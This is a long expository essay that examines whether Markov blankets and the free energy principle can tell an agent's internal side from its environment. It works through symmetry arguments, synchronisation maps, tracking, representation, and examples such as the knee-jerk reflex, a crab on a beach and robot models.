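P(E, I | B) = P(E | B) × P(I | B)

The order of the factors in a product makes no difference, so the condition stays the same when E and I trade names. The same is true of what an observer can learn. Dividing both sides by P(E | B) gives

P(I | B, E) = P(I | B)

and dividing by P(I | B) instead gives

P(E | B, I) = P(E | B)

If an observer who has seen B learns nothing more about the external coin by seeing the internal one, then they also learn nothing more about the internal coin by seeing the external one. The proof is the same when I and E are large sets of variables, such as all the states of a brain (I) and all the states of the world beyond its blanket (E).

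For the original three coins, the exchange preserves the whole distribution. The probability of any outcome is

P(e, b, i) = ½ × m(e, b) × m(b, i)

where m is 0.9 for two matching faces and 0.1 for two different ones. In the order E, B, I, the outcome heads, heads, tails has probability 0.045, and so does the reverse, tails, heads, heads. No record of tosses, however long, could show which of the outer coins was the internal one.

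This exact match is specific to the example. If coin I copied B with probability 0.7, heads, heads, tails would have probability 0.135 and its reverse 0.035, so an observer who saw enough flips could tell the outer coins apart. But B would still be a blanket in both directions, and the observer would need a further rule to decide whether the internal coin is the one that matches B more often or less often.

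The arrows in E → B → I add a direction, because changing B by hand changes the likely state of I but not of E. But an agent can be at either end of the chain. A controller is downstream when it receives a reading (room → thermometer → controller) and upstream when it sends a command (controller → heater → room).

### Exchanging all four parts

Friston divides the blanket into sensory and active states, but this doesn't settle which side is the agent, even though sensing and acting are things that agents do. His scheme rules out four direct influences. The table shows what each one becomes when external and internal states swap names, and sensory and active states do too.

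| Forbidden influence | After the exchange |
|---|---|
| external on internal | internal on external |
| internal on external | external on internal |
| internal on sensory | external on active |
| external on active | internal on sensory |

Both columns contain the same four forbidden influences. The scheme allows all the others, so the exchanged diagram fits it as well as the original.

In a telephone call, for example, Ann's voice is one of her active states and one of Ben's sensory states, and the reverse is true of Ben's voice. Either person can be treated as the internal side, with the other as part of the environment. Both descriptions are correct, and it would be odd to ask which person is really inside.

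The extra conditions that Friston and colleagues later placed on the free energy principle also still hold when internal states are swapped with external ones and active states with sensory ones. The argument about inference therefore applies both ways, so if internal and active states move as if they had an estimate of external states, then external and sensory states move as if they had an estimate of internal ones. On this reading, the medium around a cell appears to infer the cell's internal states, just as the cell appears to infer the state of the medium.

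The strengths of the influences probably distinguish the two sides in most systems, but they don't have to. Under the strictest version of those conditions, only a chain remains, linking external, sensory, active and internal states in that order. If every link is equally strong and every quantity is equally noisy, the chain is the same from either end. It still has an exact blanket, but no experiment on it could single out one end as the inside.

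### Where one starts

If a blanket does not determine which side is inside, someone has to decide that beforehand. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* describes a blanket in these terms, as a set of states that "we use to stipulatively individuate a system". Under Pearl's rule, the modeller decides by naming the starting variable.

In the preprint of their paper, Bruineberg and colleagues take a network of twenty variables and treat first node 10, then node 9, as internal. The two nodes share a child, so whichever one is internal, the other is part of its blanket. The graph and its probabilities are the same in both cases. Two of the network's variables represent observed data, and both are external whichever node is chosen, so the "sensory" states in this network aren't the observations.

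Friston accepts that the starting point matters. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2021 paper on brain imaging in which he and his co-authors write that "there is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition", and that choosing different internal states, or even a different number of them, would lead to a different partition.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm needs no starting node, but it still has to label the sides. Those labels can be unstable, as they were for the moving balls in one of its solutions for Newton's cradle.

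### The doctor's hammer

The choice of a starting node can also put strange things on an agent's boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer stretches a muscle in the patient's thigh, which sends a signal to neurons in the spinal cord, and these make the leg kick. The patient can also kick on purpose, and a third person can move the leg by kicking it. The graph is

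doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons

patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons

spinal neurons → leg movement ← third person's kick

The table shows the Markov blanket that Pearl's rule gives for each of four choices of the inside. Bruineberg and colleagues discuss two of these choices, the motor command and the spinal neurons, and the other two rows apply the same rule.

| Chosen as internal | Blanket | External |
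|---|---|---|
| Motor command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer | doctor's intention, leg movement, third person's kick |
| Spinal neurons | motor command, hammer, leg movement, third person's kick | both intentions |
| Hammer | doctor's intention, spinal neurons, motor command | patient's intention, leg movement, third person's kick |
| Patient's intention, motor command, spinal neurons and leg movement | hammer, third person's kick | doctor's intention |

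When the motor command is internal, the doctor's hammer is part of its blanket. The hammer and the command are alternative causes of the same spinal signal, so the blanket must include the hammer, just as the blanket around rain had to include the broken pipe. Friston's rule makes the hammer a sensory state because the doctor's intention is external and influences it, but few people would call a hammer in a doctor's hand part of the patient's senses. Dropping co-parents from the definition would exclude the hammer, but the remaining variables would then no longer screen off the command.

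Starting from the spinal neurons doesn't help, because the patient's intention is then external, just like the doctor's, and the patient's motor command is a sensory state, like the hammer. The third person's kick becomes an active state, although the patient has nothing to do with it.

The hammer's row mirrors the motor command's row. The whole graph keeps its shape when the doctor and the patient trade places, so someone who saw it without labels could not tell whose spinal neurons these were.

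If a modeller counts everything that belongs to the patient as internal, the hammer and the third person's kick make up the whole blanket, because a blanket always consists of the variables next to the chosen set. To get a blanket that is part of the patient, such as the skin, the modeller has to leave the skin out of the internal set, which requires already knowing where the patient's surface is.

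The rule can also give a different blanket when we start from the other side. The blanket of the three variables external to the motor command contains only the spinal neurons and the hammer, which puts the patient's intention on the far side with the command. The original, larger blanket still screens each side off from the other, but it isn't minimal for both.

Bruineberg and colleagues consider the objection that their graph is too coarse, because the hammer doesn't touch the spinal neurons. It strikes a tendon, and the stretched muscle then sends the signal. The objection is right about the hammer. If we add a node for that signal, it replaces the hammer in the blanket around the motor command, and the hammer becomes external. But the boundary is now inside the patient's leg, and a finer graph would move it further. Bruineberg and colleagues cite Anderson's argument that there is always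 a cause closer to the brain than whatever is at the retina or fingertip, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. A biologist may have good reasons to stop at the skin, but they don't come from the blanket condition.

### Four meanings of "internal"

These results seem strange only if "internal" means more than being on a chosen side. The literature uses the word in at least four ways:

- inside the skin, or inside a machine's casing
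- on the chosen side of a statistical split
- known without inference
- belonging to the agent.

In a healthy animal these roughly coincide, which makes it easy to argue for one and conclude another. They come apart in robotics. Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, model a robot as two connected systems. The internal system is the robot's "brain", meaning its processor and what it stores. The external system is the physical world, which includes the robot's own body. If x is the state of the external system and z the state of the internal one, they change as follows:

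next x = f(x, u), where u = π(z)

next z = φ(z, y), where y = h(x)

Here u is the command the brain sends to the motors, and y is what the sensors register. The functions f and φ determine how each system changes. The robot's policy π turns the state of its brain into a command, and h turns the state of the world into a sensor reading.

Sakcak and colleagues describe the connection between the two systems as symmetric. It is symmetric because swapping x with z, u with y, f with φ and π with h only exchanges the two lines of equations. The commands are the world's input, just as the sensor readings are the brain's. Readings and commands have the roles of sensory and active states, although this isn't a theory of Markov blankets.

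The purpose of the model determines which system is internal. Sakcak and colleagues take the robot's hardware as fixed and look for the simplest brain that can still carry out a task, so they draw the boundary around the part they are free to redesign. An engineer who wanted a better arm for an existing control program could reasonably draw it elsewhere.

With the line around the brain, the four meanings give different answers for different parts of a robot.

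| | Inside the casing | On the brain's side of the split | Known to the brain without inference | Belongs to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor in the arm | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pebble stuck in the arm | yes | no | no | no |
| Target position stored on a distant server that runs the control program | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Undetected fault in the processor's memory | yes | yes | no | yes |

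The arm is as much a part of the robot as the processor, yet the brain has to estimate the arm's position from sensor readings, just as it would a table's. The memory fault is on the brain's side of the split, but the control program can detect it only by running a check and interpreting the result.

Hohwy's case for a boundary at the senses depends on combining two of these meanings. In a passage that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, he contrasts "internal, known causes", meaning causes as the brain's model represents them, with the hidden causes on the other side of the blanket. Having a model of the world may well give a brain a kind of access to its own representations that it lacks to anything else. But that would be a fact about the brain, and the blanket doesn't imply it. The blanket hides each side from the other equally, so if being hidden behind it made something external, the brain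 would also be external relative to the room it is in.

Conversely, a statistical split can exist where nobody would speak of knowledge. If the spinal neurons are the internal state, the hammer is a sensory state and the doctor's intention is hidden behind it. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the neurons then infer what the doctor intends, and remark that they would be a very unusual kind of agent.

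### Sensory and active as causal terms

One way to avoid such questions is to define "sensory" and "active" without implying perception. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston and his collaborators have moved towards a purely causal reading, in which a sensory state is one that external states influence and an active state is one that influences external states. In this sense an electron could "observe" a proton and "act" by changing its energy level, and any variable can count as a measurement of another.

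This reading at least defines the labels clearly, which the literature often doesn't. Friston's 2013 paper calls a blanket state sensory if external states influence it, and active otherwise. Bruineberg and colleagues found that some later papers instead call a parent of an internal state sensory and a child of an internal state active, and don't mention co-parents. The table applies all three definitions to the blanket around the motor command.

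| Blanket state | Friston's 2013 rule | Parents and children | Purely causal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's intention | active | sensory | neither |
| Spinal neurons | active | active | active |
| Hammer | sensory | neither | sensory |

The three definitions give the same classification only for the spinal neurons. The patient's intention is active under one rule and sensory under another, and has neither role under the causal reading, because it has no direct connection to anything external. So the causal reading leaves some blanket states unclassified. It also doesn't determine which side is inside. If we treat the motor command as external, the spinal neurons become sensory instead of active, because the command influences them.

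The more serious problem is that the labels no longer have any special connection with minds. Bruineberg and colleagues expect the causal reading to disappoint early supporters, who hoped that blankets would show where an organism's senses and actions begin. If an electron has sensory states, finding them in an animal is no evidence that the animal perceives anything. A defender who wants the free energy principle to be a general law of physics can accept this, but it is harder for someone like Hohwy, who wants to use the blanket to decide what is part of a mind.

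### Whether the choice is arbitrary

One commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper treats the freedom to relabel as a serious confusion. Researchers have drawn Friston blankets around single neurons, eyes, brains and whole organisms, and the commentary objects that the theory thus uses causal language without meeting the requirements of a causal model.

The commentary illustrates this with a light that comes on in a house. Someone who sees the light can infer that somebody is home, but someone who has just pressed the switch can't. To reason correctly, the person at the switch has to treat the press as coming from outside the system they are reasoning about. Even rats are sensitive to whether a light signals food or results from their own action. Yet to a second agent, the first agent's action is just another event in the world. The commentary concludes that the line between inside and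 outside depends on the modeller's goal, and that the blankets relevant to cognition belong to an agent's own model of itself and the world.

The point about perspective is right, but it doesn't make everything a matter of choice. A researcher can decide which rat to study, but can't then decide which lever presses were that rat's own, because that is a fact about the rat.

Several defenders reply that the system being modelled limits the choice of a blanket. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Scientific Realism about Friston blankets without Literalism*, accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that blankets can represent real boundaries only if organisms literally possess blankets. If that assumption is false, some choices of blanket will represent an organism better than others.

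The charge of literalism isn't entirely fair, because Bruineberg and colleagues discuss the realist position separately from the literalist one. They object that it is easy to find some correspondence between a model and the world, but hard to find a principled reason to privilege one. Kiefer and Hohwy don't need a privileged one, since they allow for many real sets of dependencies. A house's wiring plan and plumbing plan show different things, and neither is arbitrary. Choosing a blanket is likewise no more arbitrary than any other decision about what to include in a model.

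These replies are fairly convincing about where a blanket lies, but they don't help identify which side is internal. Ramstead's test of how well a model accounts for the data can favour a blanket at the membrane over one through the middle of the cell. However, relabelling which side is internal doesn't change the model's variables, its arrows or the probability it gives to any possible observation. The two versions must therefore score equally, however much data there is.

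Data can't settle which side of a Markov blanket is internal, but calling one side internal is harmless if nobody draws a conclusion from the word. Navigators can likewise count longitude as positive to the east or to the west without changing where a ship ends up. The label becomes a problem when a writer infers from it that the internal side perceives, knows or acts and that the other side doesn't.

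Some realists try to justify that step with the free energy principle, saying that a blanket marks a living or cognitive thing only if the system inside it minimises free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this assumes we can already tell which states are sensory and which are active. Swapping internal with external states, and sensory with active ones, makes the difficulty worse, because if the principle applies to one side of a blanket, it also applies to the other. Comparing how well each side minimises free energy, much as Hohwy ranks blankets to choose among them, might still separate the two sides. But that requires a measure on which they can differ, and conditional independence isn't one.

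## Reading the two sides as tracking and tracked

To tell the two sides of a Markov blanket apart, we need a property that one side can have and the other lack. One candidate comes from the free energy principle, under which internal states carry an estimate of external states. On this reading, calling a side "internal" means only that its states track the states of the other side, regardless of where either side lies in space. "Tracking side" and "tracked side" would be clearer labels.

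The formalism permits this reading. Writers on the free energy principle often mention tracking, but none seems to have proposed these labels as a replacement. Ramstead and colleagues come closest, writing that subsets of a system "track each other". They explain that to track something is to infer it, or to come to hold the numbers that specify a probabilistic belief about it. *On Bayesian mechanics* places the blanket in the space of a system's possible states. It may coincide with a physical surface, as in a cell, but it doesn't have to.

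Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that measures the sugar under their skin and sends the reading to a phone. The phone holds an estimate of their blood sugar, so on the tracking interpretation the phone is the internal side, the blood is the external side, and the sensor reading is the blanket between them. "Internal" here means the side that does the tracking, even though the phone is outside the body and the blood is inside it.

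### The synchronisation map

Da Costa and colleagues define tracking precisely. For each blanket state, the expected internal and external states are the averages of the internal and external states that occur with it. A synchronisation map is a single function that maps the expected internal state to the expected external state for every blanket state.

Suppose that blood sugar averages 5 units and that the sensor makes random errors. Extreme readings are then likely to be partly error, so the expected blood sugar might be only 9 when the sensor reads 10, and 13 when it reads 15. If the phone displays every reading unchanged, the synchronisation map turns a displayed value m into an expected blood sugar of 5 + 0.8(m − 5).

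Such a map doesn't always exist. If the display stopped at 8, readings of 10 and 15 would both appear as 8, although the expected blood sugar would be 9 in one case and 13 in the other, and no function can map 8 to both 9 and 13. A map therefore exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to vision, where many different images on the retina produce the same signal in the visual cortex. The cortex can still track the scene without distinguishing those images, provided they all correspond to the same expected scene.

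When all the quantities follow a joint normal distribution and average zero, the expected states have simple formulas:

expected internal state = Σ_ib Σ_b⁻¹ b

expected external state = Σ_eb Σ_b⁻¹ b

Here b is the blanket state, Σ_b is the covariance matrix of the blanket quantities, and Σ_ib and Σ_eb are the covariances of the internal and external quantities with the blanket. The map follows in three steps.

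1. Start from an expected internal state m.
2. Find a blanket state that produces it. One that always works is b = Σ_b Σ_ib⁻ m, where Σ_ib⁻ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_ib, a substitute for the inverse that every matrix has.
3. Put this b into the formula for the expected external state. Σ_b⁻¹ and Σ_b cancel, which leaves σ(m) = Σ_eb Σ_ib⁻ m.

Different blanket states may produce the same m, and the condition guarantees that they all lead to the same answer. It requires Σ_eb to send to zero every vector that Σ_ib sends to zero.

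In the earlier three-quantity example from the same paper, the blanket quantity has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −½ with each of the others. Given a blanket value b, the expected internal and external states are both −b/2, so the map leaves every number unchanged.

Da Costa and colleagues then assign a belief to each internal state. The belief is a normal distribution centred on σ of that state, with the same spread as the exact distribution of the external state given the blanket. The belief is exact when the internal state equals its expected value given the blanket, but in this example the two often differ. The internal quantity has a variance of ¾, with ¼ due to the blanket and the other ½ independent of it. If the blanket quantity is 1 and the internal quantity happens to be 0, the belief centres on 0 when it should centre on −0.5. In this sense, internal states track external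 states on average.

A synchronisation map can therefore exist even when the tracking is very poor. Suppose that in the chain of coins E → B → I, the internal coin copies the blanket coin with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the expected internal state is 0.51 when B shows heads and 0.49 when it shows tails, while the expected external state is 0.9 and 0.1 in the same two cases. The map from 0.51 to 0.9 and from 0.49 to 0.1 is exact. But the internal coin shares only about 0.0002 bits of information with the external one, so nobody could learn much about E by looking at I.

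### Tracking states and tracking paths

*On Bayesian mechanics* defines the map with the most likely state, or mode, instead of the average. For a normal distribution they are the same. It distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

- In mode matching, the most likely external state has no dynamics of its own, and the only changes are random fluctuations. The paper compares this to a statistician fitting a model to data, and puts the linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied in this class.
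- In mode tracking, the most likely external state changes over time and the most likely internal state follows it. This still requires the whole system to be in a steady state.
- In path tracking, the most likely path of the internal and active states, given the path of the sensory states, looks as if it predicts the path of the external states. This doesn't require a steady state.

A young sunflower shows why paths matter. It follows the sun across the sky during the day and turns back towards the east overnight. Its present sensory state is darkness at both ten in the evening and four in the morning, so a map based on present states would give the same estimate of the sun's position at both times. The path of light over the past day distinguishes the two times because it includes the time of sunset. Anything that relies on memory to track its surroundings also needs a map based on paths.

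Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, writes that it has become clear since the 2021 paper that the proper boundary is a blanket over paths. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) defines the boundary this way from the start. Da Costa adds that a blanket over paths often implies one over states. So far there are only partial proofs of this, and the earlier example of coins that remember a toss is an exception.

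Neither version makes tracking automatic. Sengupta and Friston (2017), in *Sentient Self-Organization*, simulated an agent and its environment as two fields that follow the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, which can produce spiral waves and turbulence. A sensory field and an active field connected them, without any of the influences that Friston's scheme forbids. At a coupling strength of 0.003, the states of the agent and the environment diverged exponentially. At 0.3, the difference between them stayed constant. Sengupta and Friston then simplified the sensory and active fields so that these reflected the two sides more directly, and the difference shrank towards zero even at 0.003. They conclude that an agent needs particular kinds of receptors and effectors to synchronise with its surroundings. The tracking reading can therefore exclude some systems that have the right pattern of influences,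 which makes it more informative than the pattern alone.

### Which side does the tracking

The phone's map can also run backwards. An expected blood sugar of 9 always goes with a display of 10, and one of 13 with a display of 15, so the blood tracks the phone by the same definition. With one quantity of each kind and a joint normal distribution, tracking is always mutual if both sides depend on the blanket. The display that stops at 8 falls outside this rule, because the blood tracks the display but not the other way round. If the sensor broke and produced random numbers, the expected blood sugar would be 5 whatever the display showed. The map from display to blood would still exist, but it would be constant, and a sensible version of the tracking reading has to exclude constant maps.

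When a blanket has more than one quantity, one side can track the other without being tracked by it, even if the distribution is normal. The table shows the possibilities for a blanket with two independent quantities, b1 and b2.

| Expected internal state | Expected external state | Inside tracks outside | Outside tracks inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b1, b2) | b1 | yes | no |
| b1 | 2·b1 | yes | yes |
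| b1 | (b1, b2) | no | yes |
| b1 | b2 | no | no |

If a blanket state (b1, b2) has expected internal state (b1, b2) and expected external state b1, the expected external state can be computed from the internal one by ignoring b2. The reverse is impossible, because the blanket states (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same expected external state but different expected internal states. If the two expected states are instead b1 and 2·b1, each can be computed from the other by doubling or halving. Tracking can therefore distinguish the two sides of a blanket in some cases, but conditional independence never does.

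Unfortunately, it often picks the wrong side. Suppose a crab takes ten steps across a beach, veering left or right at random each time. Its nervous system records only the number of left turns, while the sand keeps the whole trail. If the blanket is the history of the crab's steps, the sand ends up in one of 1,024 states and the crab in one of eleven. The trail determines the count, but a count of five fits 252 different trails. So the sand tracks the crab, and not the other way around.

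Measuring the shared information doesn't support treating the crab as the side that tracks. The count and the trail share about 2.7 bits in both directions, which is all the information in the count but only about a quarter of the 10 bits in the trail. An environment that records everything an agent does will always do well on this kind of test, because the agent forgets some of what it did.

The number of dimensions can also make the environment the side that tracks. Da Costa and colleagues point out that, with randomly chosen couplings between the blanket and the inside, a synchronisation map exists with probability 1 as long as the blanket has no more dimensions than the inside. The same must hold for the outside, because the definitions are symmetric between the two sides. A blanket with fewer dimensions than either side will therefore normally give mutual tracking. If the blanket has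 more dimensions than the inside but no more than the outside, the outside will normally track the inside and not the reverse. This is the case for an automatic door that reduces a camera image to a single number, and for any agent that ignores most of what reaches its senses.

A tiny change can also turn one-way tracking into two-way tracking. Suppose b2 affects the outside, but only a thousandth as strongly as it affects the inside, so that the expected external state is (b1, 0.001·b2). The map now runs in both directions, although the difference might be too small for any instrument to detect. Measuring how well each side tracks the other, rather than whether it does, would avoid this sudden change. But a score based on the share of the other side's information that each side holds would be higher for whichever side records more, as it is on the beach.

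Another way to break the symmetry is to require that the tracked side influence the tracking side. The phone would then track the blood but not the other way round, because changing the display doesn't change anyone's blood sugar. This works well for instruments that only observe. But if the phone also controls an insulin pump, influence runs in both directions and the symmetry returns. Agents act on their surroundings by definition, so the requirement fails in the cases where we most need it. It does even worse with the crab, which shapes the trail but isn't affected by it, so only the trail could count as the tracking side.

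Defenders of the free energy principle accept that each side tracks the other. Ramstead and colleagues say that the "environment of a particle is also an agent that models the particle", where a particle is an internal side together with its blanket. Each models what the other does to the blanket they share. *On Bayesian mechanics* says that one can interchange internal and external states. Sengupta and Friston had already called the partition "symmetrical with respect to the dependency structure" and left the "fundamental distinction between internal and external states" to later papers. Their definition of synchrony requires an invertible map, so it also applies in both directions.

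This position is consistent, and it suggests that "tracking" and "tracked" describe roles that each side can play, just as two people in a conversation both speak and listen. The new labels are still an improvement, because calling the sand the tracking side leads readers to ask what it tracks and how well, whereas calling it the "internal" side may make them wonder whether it has a mind. But the labels don't identify the agent. Ramstead and colleagues also call the environment an agent, so we need another word to distinguish a crab from a beach.

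### Covariation and representation

One could object that sand doesn't really carry an estimate of anything. A trail varies with the crab's steps, but a representation is supposed to be about something and able to be wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term "representation". In the least demanding sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. This sense is symmetric, like mutual tracking, because effects represent their causes and causes represent their effects.

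Measuring tracking only by the amount of information also leaves no room for mistakes. Baker and colleagues describe a person whose glasses flip the image that enters their eyes, so that they reach left for an object on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, but it carries as much information about the location as anyone else's, so the amount of information doesn't reveal the mistake.

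The synchronisation map goes slightly beyond information, because it makes one kind of error possible. If a fault made the phone show 12 after a reading of 10, the map would turn 12 into 10.6, when the right estimate is 9. But this error is relative to the blanket and has to be occasional. If the phone always showed twice the reading, the map would include a division by two, and it would likewise undo the flipping glasses. Since the map comes from the real averages on both sides, it corrects every systematic error in advance. This is a serious limitation, because systematic errors are the ones that make people reach for things that aren't there.

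Ramstead and colleagues reply that they need only a weak notion of representation, in which carrying an estimate is enough, and that whether to call the estimate a "belief" is a matter of taste. *On Bayesian mechanics* accepts that even a stone then has a weak kind of monitoring, and says that the framework can't distinguish living from non-living things. This choice of words is hard to fault, but it means that a tracking side needn't have representations in the stronger sense that interests most philosophers. A defender therefore can't use the weak notion to show that something tracks and then draw conclusions that need the strong one.

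Baker and colleagues list three things that richer notions of representation add to information: it may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format the system can use, and the system may actually use it. The retina, for example, contains information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process it further before it is easy to read out. A goal also makes mistakes possible. Suppose a brain area responds to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If only information matters, it correctly represents "face or outlet", but if its task is to identify other people, it makes a mistake whenever it responds to an outlet.

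These additions distinguish the crab from the beach. If the crab turns back after its fifth turn to the left, it uses its count, whereas nothing in the sand uses the trail. However, we can say what is useful only if we know whose goals matter. Baker and colleagues start with an agent, defined as any system with basic goals and actions, and ask which of its internal states are representations. They allow "internal" to include the body or parts of the environment. Their criteria therefore help determine what an agent represents only after we have identified the agent.

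### Whether the estimate belongs to the observer

Another worry is that the estimate may exist only in somebody's description of the system. The standard example is James Watt's centrifugal governor, the pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The weights hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine's flywheel turns. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing outwards and the more they close the steam valve. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) discusses how the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 as an example of a system that works without representations. A computer controlling the engine would first measure the flywheel's speed and then calculate how far to move the valve, but the governor contains no symbols for the speed or the valve. The 2021 paper suggests that people are reluctant to see representations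 in the governor because its parts interact by pushing and pulling on one another.

But the governor carries an estimate by the tracking definition. Half-metre arms settle at about 45 degrees from the vertical at 50 revolutions a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 revolutions a minute, if we ignore the weight of the linkage. When the engine runs steadily, one can therefore work out its speed from the angle of the arms, and vice versa. The governor also fits the formal description of active inference, but the title of Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg's (2020) analysis, *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, suggests that the predictions may belong to whoever describes the governor.

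Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, make this worry precise. They define an interpretation of a machine as a function that assigns a belief to each of its physical states. An interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as probability theory requires whenever the machine receives new data. Consistency depends only on how the machine works, not on its actual surroundings. One machine can have several consistent interpretations that aren't equivalent.

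Suppose a counter starts at zero, goes up by one each time a tossed coin shows heads, and goes down by one each time it shows tails. One can interpret the counter as reasoning about a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and shows its favoured face nine times in ten. A count of 2 then means a belief of about 99 per cent that the coin favours heads. If one instead assumes that the favoured face comes up six times in ten, the same count means a belief of about 69 per cent. Both interpretations are consistent at every count, and inspecting the counter's mechanism gives no basis for choosing between them.

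One reply is to use the synchronisation map, which takes the surroundings into account. If the counter's world contains only coins that show their favoured face six times in ten, the map assigns 69 per cent to a count of 2, and the observer has no choice about this. But the map makes the machine's beliefs right on average, so it can't describe systematic error. With an interpretation in the sense of Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, one can say that the counter expects strongly biased coins but encounters weakly biased ones, and is therefore overconfident. However, this approach doesn't determine which beliefs the machine has. A theory of what a system tracks would ideally determine the system's beliefs while allowing them to be mistaken, which probably requires facts about its history or purpose.

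*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) applies the method of interpretations to agents and their environments. Each state of the agent corresponds to a set of possible states of the environment. After a bump, the state of a robot vacuum cleaner might correspond to all the positions next to a wall. A state that leaves every position open expresses complete uncertainty, and one that leaves none open is a contradiction, which the paper compares to believing that 0 = 1. If the robot actually bumped into a cat in the middle of the room, its belief is false. This defines error clearly, but only after an observer has chosen an interpretation.

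Ramstead and colleagues think that the worry about observers is naive. Physical systems don't have to calculate their own trajectories for physicists to describe them with equations, and the free energy principle likewise describes systems only as behaving *as if* they were making inferences. *On Bayesian mechanics* adds that, without "breaking the blanket", one can't meaningfully distinguish a system that makes inferences from one that only looks as if it does. That may be true for an observer who can see only the surface, but neuroscientists regularly record activity inside brains. Da Costa and colleagues' proposed test for a synchronisation map even requires measurements of an organism's internal states, its surroundings and the interface between them. If researchers can look inside to find out whether a map exists, they can also look for the process that produces it.

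*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) draws a more useful distinction between being a model and having one. The governor is a model of its engine for an outside observer, who can read the engine's speed from the governor's arms. A brain that makes predictions and corrects them when they turn out wrong has a model, which it uses to make inferences. According to the paper, researchers are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads them to testable predictions they wouldn't otherwise have made. If a sunflower has a model of the day, for instance, it should keep turning for a while under a lamp that never moves. Nobody would make a similar prediction about a governor, whose arms drop as soon as the spindle stops.

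## Properties that belong to both sides at once

A Markov blanket divides variables into two sides and a boundary, but many properties of an agent are relational, meaning that they depend on the states of two things together. A crab's distance from its food, for example, depends on where both are. Other examples are whether a hand is holding a cup, whether an animal suits its niche and whether a belief is accurate. If "internal" means "inside the body", none of these properties has an obvious place in the partition. Some of them do have a place if the two sides are read as what tracks and what is tracked.

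### The distance to food

Suppose a crab's body is at position a, some food is at position f, and the distance between them is d = f − a. If "internal" means bodily, a is internal and f is external, but d is in neither the body nor the food. Assigning d to one side by convention doesn't solve the problem. If d counts as internal, the internal states determine f, because f = a + d. Conditional independence would then require the blanket alone to determine f. Counting d as external causes the same problem for a, because a = f − d.

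Now suppose that the tracking side is only a memory m in the crab's nervous system, and that a sensor responding to d sets this memory:

positions of body and food → distance → sensor reading → memory

The memory now tracks the crab's body too, so a, f and d are all on the tracked side. Given the sensor reading, the memory provides no further information about any of them, so the reading is a Markov blanket.

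For example, suppose the crab and the food are each equally likely to be at either end of a tide pool, independently, and the ends are a metre apart. The crab's sensor is meant to register a strong smell if they are at the same end and a weak one otherwise, and it is right with probability 0.9. The memory copies the sensor's reading correctly with probability 0.9. The memory then shares 0.32 bits with the distance between the crab and the food, just as the outer coins did with each other, but it shares no information with either position alone.

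In the same pool, the bodily split fails even if we leave d out. The smell depends on both the crab's position and the food's, so it is a collider, like the wet pavement. The two positions are independent, but they share 0.53 bits of information given the smell, because if a crab at the left end smells food strongly, the food is probably at the left end too.

The tracking split stays this simple only until the crab moves. Suppose the crab stays put if it remembers a strong smell and crosses the pool if it remembers a weak one. Its memory now affects the new distance. If the smell was weak, a crab that remembered it correctly has crossed and is probably next to the food, while one that misremembered it has stayed and is probably still a metre away. Given only the original reading, the memory and the size of the new distance share 0.21 bits of information. Adding the crab's action to the blanket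 brings this back to zero. Over many readings and moves, the blanket has to include the whole history of both, and is then called a time-unrolled blanket.

### Robots whose bodies are part of the world

Roboticists routinely divide systems as in the crab illustration. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) counts a mobile robot's position and orientation, or the angles of an arm's joints, as states of the external system. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) defines an agent as something with a physical body but assigns the body to the external world. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) cites a similar rule from reinforcement learning, where the environment is whatever the agent can't change arbitrarily. A robot's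 arm is part of the environment by this rule, because the controller can push it but can't simply set it to any position.

In such a model, the external states can be relational. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (Weinstein, 2025) gives the example of a rod-shaped robot in a flat environment, where each external state is one way of placing the rod in that environment. The distance from the rod's tip to a wall is therefore a function of the external state, and does not have to be divided between the agent and the environment.

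Weinstein also describes a drawback of this convenience. If the rod acquires a joint, the set of possible placements, the motor commands, the sensor function and the robot's policy all change, and nothing in the model connects the old versions with the new ones. Similarly, if the robot moves to a new room, the model can't be used to work out what the robot's camera will register there, although a camera responds to light in the same way everywhere. Weinstein finds it ironic that researchers who emphasise how closely body and environment are connected now need mathematics that can separate them.

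Zahedi and Ay face the same cost when they try to measure how much of a behaviour comes from the body and its surroundings instead of the controller. In Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, the "world" W is everything physical, including the body, and only the controller and its incoming and outgoing signals are on the other side. One of their measures is

1 − MI(W′; A | W) / log |W|

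where W′ is the next state of the world, A is the signal to the motors and |W| is the number of possible world states. The measure is high when the motor signal adds little to what the present state of the world already reveals about the next one. Their clearest example is the Passive Dynamic Walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope without any controller. With no motor signal, the measure takes its maximum value of 1. But the walking depends on a match between the legs and the slope, and stops if either changes. Since both are part of W, the measure can't show how much each contributes.

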